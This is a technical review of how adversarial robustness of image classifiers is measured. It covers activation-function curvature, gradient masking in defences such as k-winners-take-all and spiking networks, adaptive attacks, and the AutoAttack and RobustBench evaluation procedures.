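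An activation function can reduce overfitting without being smooth. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant k instead of setting them to zero. It still has a corner at zero, but the slope changes there by only 1 − k rather than 1. With k = 0.5, the difference between training and test robustness was 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU. Test robustness was slightly lower, at 48.7% compared with 49.5%.

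Singla and colleagues also varied the curvature of SiLU directly by using x · s(βx), where a larger β makes the bend sharper. As β increased from 0.5 to 10, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 47.0% to 89.2% on training images and from 45.2% to 50.6% on test images. Low curvature therefore reduced overfitting, but the more sharply curved versions were more robust on test images. With early stopping, the version with β = 10 beat ReLU by 0.33 points.

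Their scores come from 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. A difference as small as 0.33 could disappear or reverse under a stronger attack.

### The reported optimum between 4 and 10

Yu and colleagues looked for the best curvature systematically. They used a family of functions with two settings, α for sharpness and β for the form (this β differs from the one in the SiLU experiment above). The family starts with a tunable softplus:

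β = 0: f₀(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx))

To get the next form, take the derivative and multiply it by x. One application gives a tunable SiLU, and a second gives a more complicated function:

β = 1: f₁(x) = x · f₀′(x) = x · s(αx)

β = 2: f₂(x) = x · f₁′(x)

Replacing h(x) with g(x) = x · h′(x) doubles the second derivative at zero, because g″(x) = 2h″(x) + x · h‴(x) and the last term vanishes when x = 0. The maximum second derivative is α/4 for the softplus form, α/2 for the SiLU form and α for the third. An experimenter can therefore give all three the same maximum curvature by choosing a different α for each.

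The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with α ranging from 1 to 50. Each network was tested with AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. The three forms gave clearly different curves when robustness was plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when it was plotted against curvature (the maximum second derivative), up to a curvature of about 15. Robustness rose until curvature reached about 4, peaked somewhere between 4 and 10, and then declined, most steeply for the third form.

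Ordinary SiLU has a curvature of 0.5, far below that range. A tunable SiLU falls within it only when α is between 8 and 20, and a tunable softplus only when α is between 16 and 40. At a curvature of 7, the three forms scored between 54.5% and 54.8%. GELU, the best of the standard functions, scored 51.7%, while ReLU scored 51.4% and ordinary SiLU 48.1%.

Each setting had only one training run. The 6.7-point gap between ordinary and sharpened SiLU is far larger than the run-to-run variation that Gowal and colleagues found. The exact boundaries at 4 and 10 are less certain, because they depend on small differences between neighbouring networks. If Yu and colleagues chose a curvature of 7 using the same test results, the comparison slightly favours their functions.

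Dai and colleagues provide some independent support. They had already found with AutoAttack that sharpening SiLU and softplus improved robustness up to a point. They also let training adjust α. For the SiLU form, α ended at 9.4 in ResNet-18 and 10.9 in the Wide ResNet, which correspond to curvatures of 4.7 and 5.5. For the softplus form, it ended at 27.3 and 39.8, or curvatures of 6.8 and 9.9. All four curvatures lie between 4 and 10. But when they fixed α by hand, the best value for SiLU was about 5, a curvature of only 2.5.

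Curvature does not explain the ranking of functions with different shapes. In Yu and colleagues' table, ELU has a higher curvature (1.0) than GELU, SiLU or Mish, another smooth function, but the lowest score, 43.1%. The table also lists Mish's curvature as 0.362, although its formula, x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), has a second derivative of 0.64 at zero. It is safer to conclude only that curvature predicts robustness well within this family.

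Yu and colleagues describe the optimal range as "architecture-agnostic", based on two residual convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10. The range also held with three methods of adversarial training and on CIFAR-100. But they did not test a transformer or a convolutional network without residual connections.

Their explanation is that moderate curvature leads training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less. Earlier research has associated such regions with better performance on new data. They derived how an activation function's second derivative enters the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and found that these derivatives of the loss were smallest when the curvature was between 4 and 10. But the derivation covers fully connected networks with a squared-error loss, and the measurements come from networks that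 had no adversarial training. The explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly on adversarially trained networks.

### Networks that compute the same function

A little algebra shows that α does not change what a network can compute. The tunable SiLU is an ordinary SiLU with its input multiplied by α and its output divided by α:

x · s(αx) = (1/α) · SiLU(αx)

Suppose a trained network uses the tunable SiLU with α = 14, which has a curvature of 7. A developer can adjust the neighbouring weights and normalisation parameters so that each activation function's input is multiplied by 14 and its output is divided by 14. The network can then use ordinary SiLU, which has a curvature of 0.5, and still give the same output for every image. The two networks have the same true robust accuracy and the same gradient with respect to the image, so PGD would take the same steps on both, apart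 from rounding errors.

The 6.7-point gap between ordinary and sharpened SiLU therefore comes from training, which found better weights with one than with the other, and not from what the two designs can represent. Dai and colleagues make the same argument about a version of ReLU with an adjustable slope for positive inputs, which can represent the same classifiers as ordinary ReLU. In their Wide ResNet, this version scored 45.1% while ordinary ReLU scored 52.0%, and they attribute such differences to optimisation.

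This may also explain why weight decay had such an effect on smooth functions. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant and leaves the corner just as sharp. SiLU, however, is nearly a straight line close to zero, so if weight decay shrinks its inputs, the network becomes more nearly linear and less able to fit adversarial examples. Exempting the scale parameters of batch normalisation from weight decay would reduce this shrinkage, and a larger α would compensate for it. This explanation would be consistent with SiLU's poor results on training images, though none of these experiments isolates the effect.

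The rescaled network shows why it would not work to adjust a standard's test or pass mark according to a model's activation function, for example by giving extra scrutiny to functions with a curvature outside the optimal range. The same classifier can have a curvature of 7 in one file and 0.5 in another. A test that measures only how the classifier responds to altered images correctly gives both files the same score.

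A standard can also score a finished model without separating the effects of training from those of design, since both change how many images an attacker can get the model to misclassify. The separation matters when someone wants to apply one model's score to another. A supplier can't rely on the old score after replacing an activation function and retraining the network, or after changing the weight decay while keeping the same architecture.

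### Transformers and convolutional networks

Comparisons between families of architectures can be misleading in the same way. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, for example, usually differ in more than their main mechanism. A convolutional network slides filters across a picture, while a vision transformer divides the picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. But convolutional networks also commonly use ReLU and transformers GELU, and developers train them with different optimisers and data augmentation. These other differences may have contributed to the conclusion of earlier research that transformers were more robust to adversarial attack than convolutional networks.

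*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Under PGD, ResNet-50 scored 32.3% and DeiT-S scored 40.3%. Giving ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser and data augmentation did not help, but replacing its ReLU with GELU raised its score to 40.3%. The GELU version also matched DeiT-S under AutoAttack, where DeiT-S scored 35.5%.

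Replacing the activation function thus eliminated the apparent eight-point gap between the two families of architecture. The gain is close to the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues found for SiLU in the same convolutional network. The comparison covers only one network from each family and one training procedure, so it does not show that the two families are equally robust in general. But an evaluator who relied only on the original scores would have credited the transformer's main mechanism with an advantage that depended on the choice of activation function.

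The study's default training setup worked for ResNet-50 but failed on DeiT-S, which scored only about 4% under 5-step PGD. Holding the training recipe constant can put one architecture at a serious disadvantage if the recipe was developed for the other. The alternative is to tune the recipe for each architecture, but the comparison then includes the skill and effort that went into tuning.

### How much the test attack could explain

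The evidence on training comes mostly from scores, so it matters whether activation functions also affect the attack that produces them. Xie and colleagues measured this directly in one case by attacking ReLU networks with fixed weights, using single-step PGD once with ReLU's own slope and once with the slope of the sharpened softplus. The smoother slope lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on a network without adversarial training, and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. Since the networks had not changed, both differences are part of the measurement gap.

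If ReLU's corner makes the attack slightly less effective, the scores overstate the ReLU baseline's robustness and understate the benefit of a smooth function. The effect was also below one point on the adversarially trained network, and it should be smaller with a 200-step attack than with a one-step attack. It cannot account for SiLU's gain of 9.3 points on ImageNet.

Masking from single-step training is a more serious possibility. Gowal and colleagues warn that training attacks with fewer than seven steps often produce networks with misleading gradients unless developers take special care. Xie and colleagues checked for this by giving the attack on their SiLU network more steps. The score fell from 48.7% with 5 steps to 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. When they raised the limit to 16 pixel levels, the attack defeated the network completely, as expected if the gradients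 were useful.

The levelling off shows that more steps of the same attack would lower accuracy little further, but a different attack might lower it more. DeiT-S scored almost five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and ResNet-50 with GELU matched DeiT-S under both attacks. The 42.3% for SiLU therefore probably overestimates true robust accuracy by a few points. The ReLU baseline may also be too high, and the published scores do not show whether it is too high by the same amount.

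A training method can produce a much larger gap between two tests' scores without any change of architecture. Gowal and colleagues trained one large network with MART, a method that gives extra weight to images the network already gets wrong. The network scored 71.1% under 20-step PGD and 60.6% under their stronger combination of attacks. The weaker test overstated the network's robustness by at least 10.4 points, more than the largest gain any of these studies reports from replacing ReLU with SiLU.

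## Components that mislead gradient attacks

A gradient attack such as PGD uses the slope of the loss at the current image to choose its next step. The attack fails if that slope is zero, if it changes at random each time the model runs, or if it is accurate only over a distance shorter than one step. A component that causes any of these problems can add tens of percentage points to measured robust accuracy even if every adversarial example within the perturbation budget remains.

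### Seven defences out of nine

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from one year of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine defences were claimed to be robust to white-box attack, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation budgets set by the original papers.

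Masking had three causes. Some defences contained a step with no usable slope, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. For example, if each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left. The table gives one example of each cause, all with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8 pixel levels.

| Defence | Cause of masking | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
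|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image at random before classifying it | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet (CIFAR-10) | "Purifies" the image through a long series of computations | 46% | 9% |

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the levels claimed in the original papers. All nine were new defences, and masking may be rarer in models whose developers were not trying to stop an attack.

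Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking that an evaluator can look for:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not produce more failures.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone built a new attack. Accuracy was 80% under the original paper's white-box attack but 67% on images altered to fool a different network.

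### Two standard corrections

When a component has no usable gradient, the attacker can use the gradient of a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real component in the forward pass and uses the smooth function's gradient in the backward pass. Xie and colleagues attacked ReLU networks this way, using the gradient of a softplus. If a defence cleans an image before classifying it, the cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can often treat the cleaning step as the identity function in the backward pass.

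The attack is stronger when the substitute appears only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

The correction for randomness is to average. If r stands for the model's random choices, the attacker draws n sets of them and follows the mean gradient:

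g(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(fᵣ(x), y)

This is called expectation over transformation. One of the seven defences switched off units at random, and its developers had tested it with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step, and fixing a division by numbers close to zero, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The developers of random resizing had attacked their own model using a small, fixed set of random patterns, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Their attack had overfitted to those patterns, and averaging over newly drawn patterns defeated the model.

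Both corrections are tools for adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, masked gradients on purpose. They asked if a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", and proposed replacing ReLU with an activation function that looks at a whole layer at once. It keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

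φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values of y, and 0 otherwise

The developer sets k as a fixed share γ of the layer's size. With γ = 0.1, a tenth of the units stay active.

The output jumps because a tiny change can alter which units win. Suppose a layer produces the values 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, k is 2, and a unit in the next layer multiplies the three values by 1, 2 and −2. The first two values win, so the next unit receives 5.00 + 6.02 = 11.02. If a small change to the image swaps the last two values, the third wins in place of the second, and the next unit receives 5.00 − 6.02 = −1.02. With ReLU, all three values would have counted both times, and the total would have moved only from 5.02 to 4.98.

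The network is linear between jumps, so it has a gradient there, but the gradient does not indicate where the next jump is. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer even a small change to the input very probably alters the set of winners. They also argued that training still works because jumps are rare when the weights change instead of the image. They knew of no smooth approximation to the function, and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

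In the original tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, k-winners-take-all beat ReLU under every training method tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then attacked the released defence at practically the same perturbation limit.

| Training | ReLU, original tests | k-winners-take-all, original tests | k-winners-take-all, adaptive attack |
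|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues put the originally claimed robustness of the adversarially trained network at 50.0%, so the original tests overstated it by about 50 points.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps, up from 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss close to an image, they saw plateaus separated by sudden drops and rises, even for changes to the image of less than 0.1%. They then computed the gradient at 20,000 random points around the current image at each step and followed the mean. The network is deterministic, but the jumps in its loss act like noise, and averaging over nearby points recovers the broader slope. The sampled points may lie outside the perturbation budget, because only the final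 image has to stay inside it. After 100 steps of this attack, the network classified almost none of the images correctly.

This attack needs about two million gradient computations per image, compared with a few dozen for an ordinary PGD run. But it uses no new technique, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a black-box attack that queries the model directly could also have exposed the problem.

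The only black-box test in the original paper was a transfer attack, which used images altered to fool another network. It left the adversarially trained network with 73.4% accuracy, higher than the white-box score, so Xiao and colleagues saw no sign of the masking that Athalye and colleagues had described. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this attack weak and notes that it did not adapt to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claimed accuracy of 50% or less. Comparing black-box and white-box scores revealed masking in thermometer encoding but not in k-winners-take-all, so passing that check is weak evidence that a test is sound.

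The k-winners-take-all activation function also seems to have made the network less robust. An adversarially trained ReLU network keeps over 40% accuracy under much stronger attacks than a few dozen steps of PGD, while the k-winners-take-all network kept 0.16%. Adversarial training only makes a network resist the examples that the training attack finds, and here that attack failed as badly as the one used in the original test. The original comparison put k-winners-take-all 7 points ahead of ReLU, but it was probably about 40 points behind.

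### Spiking neural networks

Developers choose spiking neural networks mainly to save energy, especially on specialised chips, but the design also masks gradients. Each unit, modelled on a nerve cell, accumulates its inputs over several time steps in a quantity called the membrane potential. It sends a 1 (a spike) when the potential passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The output is therefore a step function of the potential. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so PGD with the exact gradient would never leave its starting point.

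Training needs gradients too, so developers substitute a smooth curve for the slope of the step. They call it a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

g(u) = α / (2 · [1 + (παu/2)²])

where u is the distance between the potential and the threshold, and α sets how sharp the curve is. With α = 2, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 10, the two values are 5 and 0.02. A sharp curve imitates the step more closely but gives almost no signal from units far from the threshold.

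The surrogate is a training tool and plays no part in computing the trained network's outputs. The network's true robust accuracy therefore doesn't depend on which surrogate the evaluator picks, but its measured robust accuracy can. Evaluators have commonly reused the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make attacks ineffective and give "a false sense of security". It runs 10-step PGD separately with each of several surrogates and counts an attack as successful if it works with any of them. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) used units' firing rates to avoid the step function, and its attack outperformed the usual surrogate-gradient attack.

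Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in June 2026, choose the sharpness separately for each unit, time step and image. They measure how far the signal has vanished by the share of the surrogate curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than the unit does. At the threshold this share is 0, and far away it approaches 1. They prove that its average stays below a chosen ceiling if

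α = ω / (average distance of the unit from the threshold)

where ω (omega) is a constant that depends on the ceiling. The attack keeps a running average of each unit's distance as it alters the image and updates α at every step. With a ceiling of 0.87, the distribution over the units of one network peaked at 0.867, so nearly every unit had about the sharpest curve that still gave a signal. With fixed values of α, the units were spread much more widely.

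Even with a better gradient, PGD and a version of it with automatic step sizes had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, which suggests that the loss is very uneven. Wang and colleagues therefore also built a search method that smooths its direction over successive steps and limits how far any one pixel can move in each step.

Wang and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CIFAR-10 for event cameras, which record changes in brightness. They trained the networks with one of four adversarial training methods, each using 5-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. They compared the combination with five earlier ways of approximating the gradient, using 100 attack steps by default. They report substantially higher attack success rates across training methods, network designs and types of unit, and conclude that researchers have "significantly overestimated" the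 robustness of current spiking networks.

This conclusion is hard to dispute for the networks they attacked, because a valid altered image that changes the label proves that the network can be fooled on that image. The attacks do not show that spiking networks are less robust than ordinary ones after equally thorough testing. The number of failures the search still misses is also unknown, and if two improvements to the search exposed many more, a third might do the same.

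A weak gradient in a spiking network can hinder an attack without making the network robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that adversarial attacks are inherently limited when most entries of the input gradient are zero. That would be a benefit if the network's output hardly responded to most pixels. But the gradient comes partly from a surrogate derivative, which can be close to zero for a unit that a slightly larger change would push over its threshold. The same doubt applies to *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which supports its defence partly with a plot of the loss staying stable under FGSM. The loss could also stay stable because the gradient points FGSM in an unhelpful direction.

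The training method can also mislead an evaluator. Some spiking networks learn through local rules that send error signals back through fixed random connections. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks using these local signals can be ineffective. Its own attack instead computes the gradient on a surrogate network and uses it in FGSM or PGD. The trained network is the same under both attacks, so the masking came from the evaluator's choice of gradient.

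### Oscillatory predictive learning

The same question is still open for a newer design. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network's units are oscillators, arrows of fixed length that start in random directions and turn over several steps in response to the image and neighbouring oscillators. Before it learns the labels, the network goes through predictive pretraining, in which it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

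Because the network is random, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised models, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. They also ran PGD with five restarts and five draws, Square Attack (a black-box search that uses the model's scores) and a transfer attack from an ordinary ResNet-50. All results below use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Oscillators only | Oscillators with predictive pretraining |
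|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Not given | 76.1% |
| Square Attack | Not given | 81.8% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.1% | 70.6% |

These attacks are adapted to the model only by averaging over the random starting directions. This deals with the randomness, but none of the attacks targets the oscillators' repeated updates. An evaluator could try averaging over neighbouring images, as Tramèr and colleagues did, or transferring attacks from a closely related oscillator network instead of a ResNet.

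Some of the evidence suggests that the robustness is real. PGD accuracy fell steadily from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100, and Square Attack was less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. The network also handled random noise better than the comparison models. In one set of runs, switching off the random starting directions did not eliminate the measured robustness, so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the score.

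However, images made for a different network, without using any information about the oscillators, lowered accuracy by 6 points more than the main white-box attack. This is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. They still present 76.6% as their main result, 5.3 points above the best earlier randomised defence in their comparison (71.3%). The transfer attack alone removes that lead, although the earlier defence might also lose accuracy under further attacks.

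The benefit of predictive pretraining also depends on the attack, at 11.7 points under AutoAttack and 3.5 under transfer. Without pretraining, AutoAttack does more damage than transfer, as is normal, so pretraining may have made the gradients less useful to attacks as well as making the network more robust.

A small architectural change, letting each oscillator turn in four dimensions instead of two, had a far larger effect. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.1%, and measured robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that the two-dimensional version ties the oscillators together so tightly that an attack cannot shift individual features. Gradient masking that occurs only in the two-dimensional version would produce the same drop. Raising ε until the attack fools the network on every image would help distinguish these explanations, but all the L-infinity tests used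 ε = 8/255.

### Does adapting the attack make the test depend on architecture?

An evaluator who averages over 20,000 neighbouring points for one network and takes 20 plain PGD steps on another has run two different procedures. If the attack has to change with the model, it may seem impossible to specify the test independently of architecture. The score will also depend on the evaluator's skill and the available computing power.

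The usual reply is that the rule for adapting an attack can be the same for every model, even if the resulting attacks differ. Such a rule might require the evaluator to attack the complete model, replace any unusable gradient with a smooth approximation, average over any randomness, and include an attack that needs no gradient. These instructions don't mention any architecture, but they lead to ordinary PGD and a black-box search for a ReLU network, and to surrogate gradients for a spiking network.

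The test should also combine the attacks image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack defeats images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another defeats images 21 to 50. The model scores 70% against each attack, but only 50% of the images survive both. Xiao and colleagues reported the lowest score of any single attack, which can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it.

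This reply is right that an equal measurement gap matters more than an identical procedure. When the attack is fixed, the measurement gap can vary, by about 50 points in the case of k-winners-take-all. Adapting the attack changes the procedure to reduce that gap.

Evaluators who follow the same rule can still get different results. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Xiao and colleagues could have followed the rule above in good faith and still reported about 50%. They had looked for a smooth approximation and found none, their network had no randomness to average over, and their transfer attack needed no gradient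 from the network under test. The rule lacked an instruction to average over neighbouring inputs, which is easy to add now that someone has shown it works.

A rule can come much closer to determining the attack when it only has to cover one family of designs. Wang and colleagues' formula for spiking networks sets the sharpness of each unit from that unit's own behaviour, and they applied it to several types of spiking unit without redesigning it. The formula assumes that units have thresholds, so it does not apply to oscillators.

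The objection that some models take more effort to attack than others is weaker. Athalye and colleagues argue that if finding an adversarial example takes one second on one model and ten on another, the second model is no more robust. They are right when the score is meant to estimate true robust accuracy, and the evaluator should then put in as much effort as the model requires. Someone who wants to know how much effort an attack would take needs a different measurement.

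A failure within the budget is valid however the attacker found it, so a standard could accept failures from any adaptive attack, including one developed after the standard was written. A high score is harder to judge, and it deserves more trust for a ReLU network, which researchers have attacked for over a decade, than for an oscillator network that only one group has tested.

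## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one procedure for every classifier

Adaptive attacks depend on the skill of whoever designs them. AutoAttack avoids this by running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. They had found that researchers could overestimate robustness even when they tried to follow evaluation guidelines. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank its models, so AutoAttack is probably the closest equivalent to a test that a standards body could write once and apply to every classifier.

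### The four attacks

| Attack | Information it uses | What it searches for | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient of the usual training loss | Any wrong label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | Gradient of a loss built from ratios of logits | One chosen wrong label per run | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Gradients of the logits | The smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps |
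| Square Attack | The model's scores only | Any wrong label | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) treats the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong one as flat and looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses it. It succeeds if that change fits within the perturbation budget. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

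The evaluator runs the four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images where the earlier attacks failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The nine chosen labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They are all the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore searches some tasks more thoroughly than others, even with the same settings.

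### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD keeps its step size fixed, and the best value varies from model to model. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a large number of steps does not by itself make an attack strong. APGD adjusts the step size according to its progress:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which is 16 pixel levels when the limit is 8.
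2. Check progress at set points that come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it too if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, continue from the altered image with the highest loss so far.

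At least 17 of the first 22 steps, for example, must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. Large steps search the full range of allowed perturbations, and smaller steps then refine the best one found. Each step also includes part of the previous one, so the early search doesn't change direction too abruptly.

Croce and Hein fixed the rule's constants for all models, leaving only the number of steps to choose. The automatic rule still suited some models more than others. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the other 11 had masked gradients, and a very large fixed step worked better on those.

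### Large logits and the DLR loss

The cross-entropy loss is −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The model calculates its probabilities from the logits z:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then

−(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. If p_y is almost 1, every term is multiplied by a number close to zero.

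Suppose a model with three labels gives an image the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. A developer then multiplies the weights and constants of the last layer by 100. All the logits become 100 times as large, but their order stays the same, so no prediction changes.

| | Original model | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 500, 300, 100 |
| Margin between the top two | 2 | 200 |
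| Probability of the second label | 0.117 | About 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Usable | Zero |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds 10⁻⁸⁷ to zero and p_y to 1. PGD with the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but it doesn't move when the gradient is zero, because zero has no sign.

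The two models have the same architecture and the same true robust accuracy, but their measured robust accuracy under cross-entropy PGD can differ greatly because of one constant in the last layer. Comparing only models with the same architecture would therefore not be enough to eliminate this difference.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

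In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong label.

The effect is large in practice. One published CIFAR-10 network classified 79.7% of attacked images correctly under cross-entropy APGD but 41.2% under the targeted DLR version. Nearly all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The most extreme case in Croce and Hein's tests was a defence that scored 89.5% under cross-entropy APGD and 0% under targeted DLR.

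### The minimum number of classes

The DLR loss needs a third-highest logit, so it does not work for a model with two classes, such as a malware detector that labels files as harmful or harmless. Changing the denominator would not solve this. If adding a constant to both logits doesn't change the loss, the loss can depend only on the difference between them. If rescaling the logits doesn't change it either, it can depend only on the sign of that difference. Such a loss is flat everywhere except at the boundary between the labels, so its gradient is useless to an attacker.

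The targeted version in AutoAttack needs a fourth logit as well:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest logit − average of third- and fourth-highest logits)

Here t is the chosen wrong label. With the original denominator, choosing the third-ranked label in the example would give a loss of −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and any logits in the same order would give the same loss. The standard setting of nine targets also requires at least ten classes.

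An evaluator can use fewer targets or another loss for a classifier with fewer labels, but this changes the procedure. AutoAttack is independent of a model's internal layers only if the model outputs one logit for each of several labels. A system that writes sentences does not give its answer as a single set of label logits.

### Results on published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which requires much more computation.

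The separate results show why AutoAttack needs four parts. The first three networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 images, and attacks on them could change each pixel by at most about 8 levels. The last classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacks on it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Cross-entropy APGD | Targeted DLR APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
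|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, by Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Large logits | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST digits | 95.3% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, which classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on this network, though it was the weakest on Mądry and colleagues' network. An evaluator who used only FAB would have ranked k-winners-take-all far above ordinary adversarial training, but it scores 25 points lower under the full AutoAttack.

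The version of AutoAttack for randomised models averages its gradients, uses the untargeted losses, leaves out FAB and shortens Square Attack to 1,000 iterations. FAB is unsuitable because it stops very close to the boundary between labels, where a small random variation can undo its result. The evaluator therefore has to look at how a model works before choosing which version to run.

### Models that RobustBench excludes

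When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in 2021, they admitted only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The model's output must in general have a nonzero gradient with respect to the input. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels fails this condition, and attacks that need no gradient are usually weaker.
- The model must contain no randomness when it classifies an image. Averaging over random draws is not always enough to defeat a randomised model. Such a model can also give one image different labels on different runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy.
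- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, for instance to search for a cleaned version of it first. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

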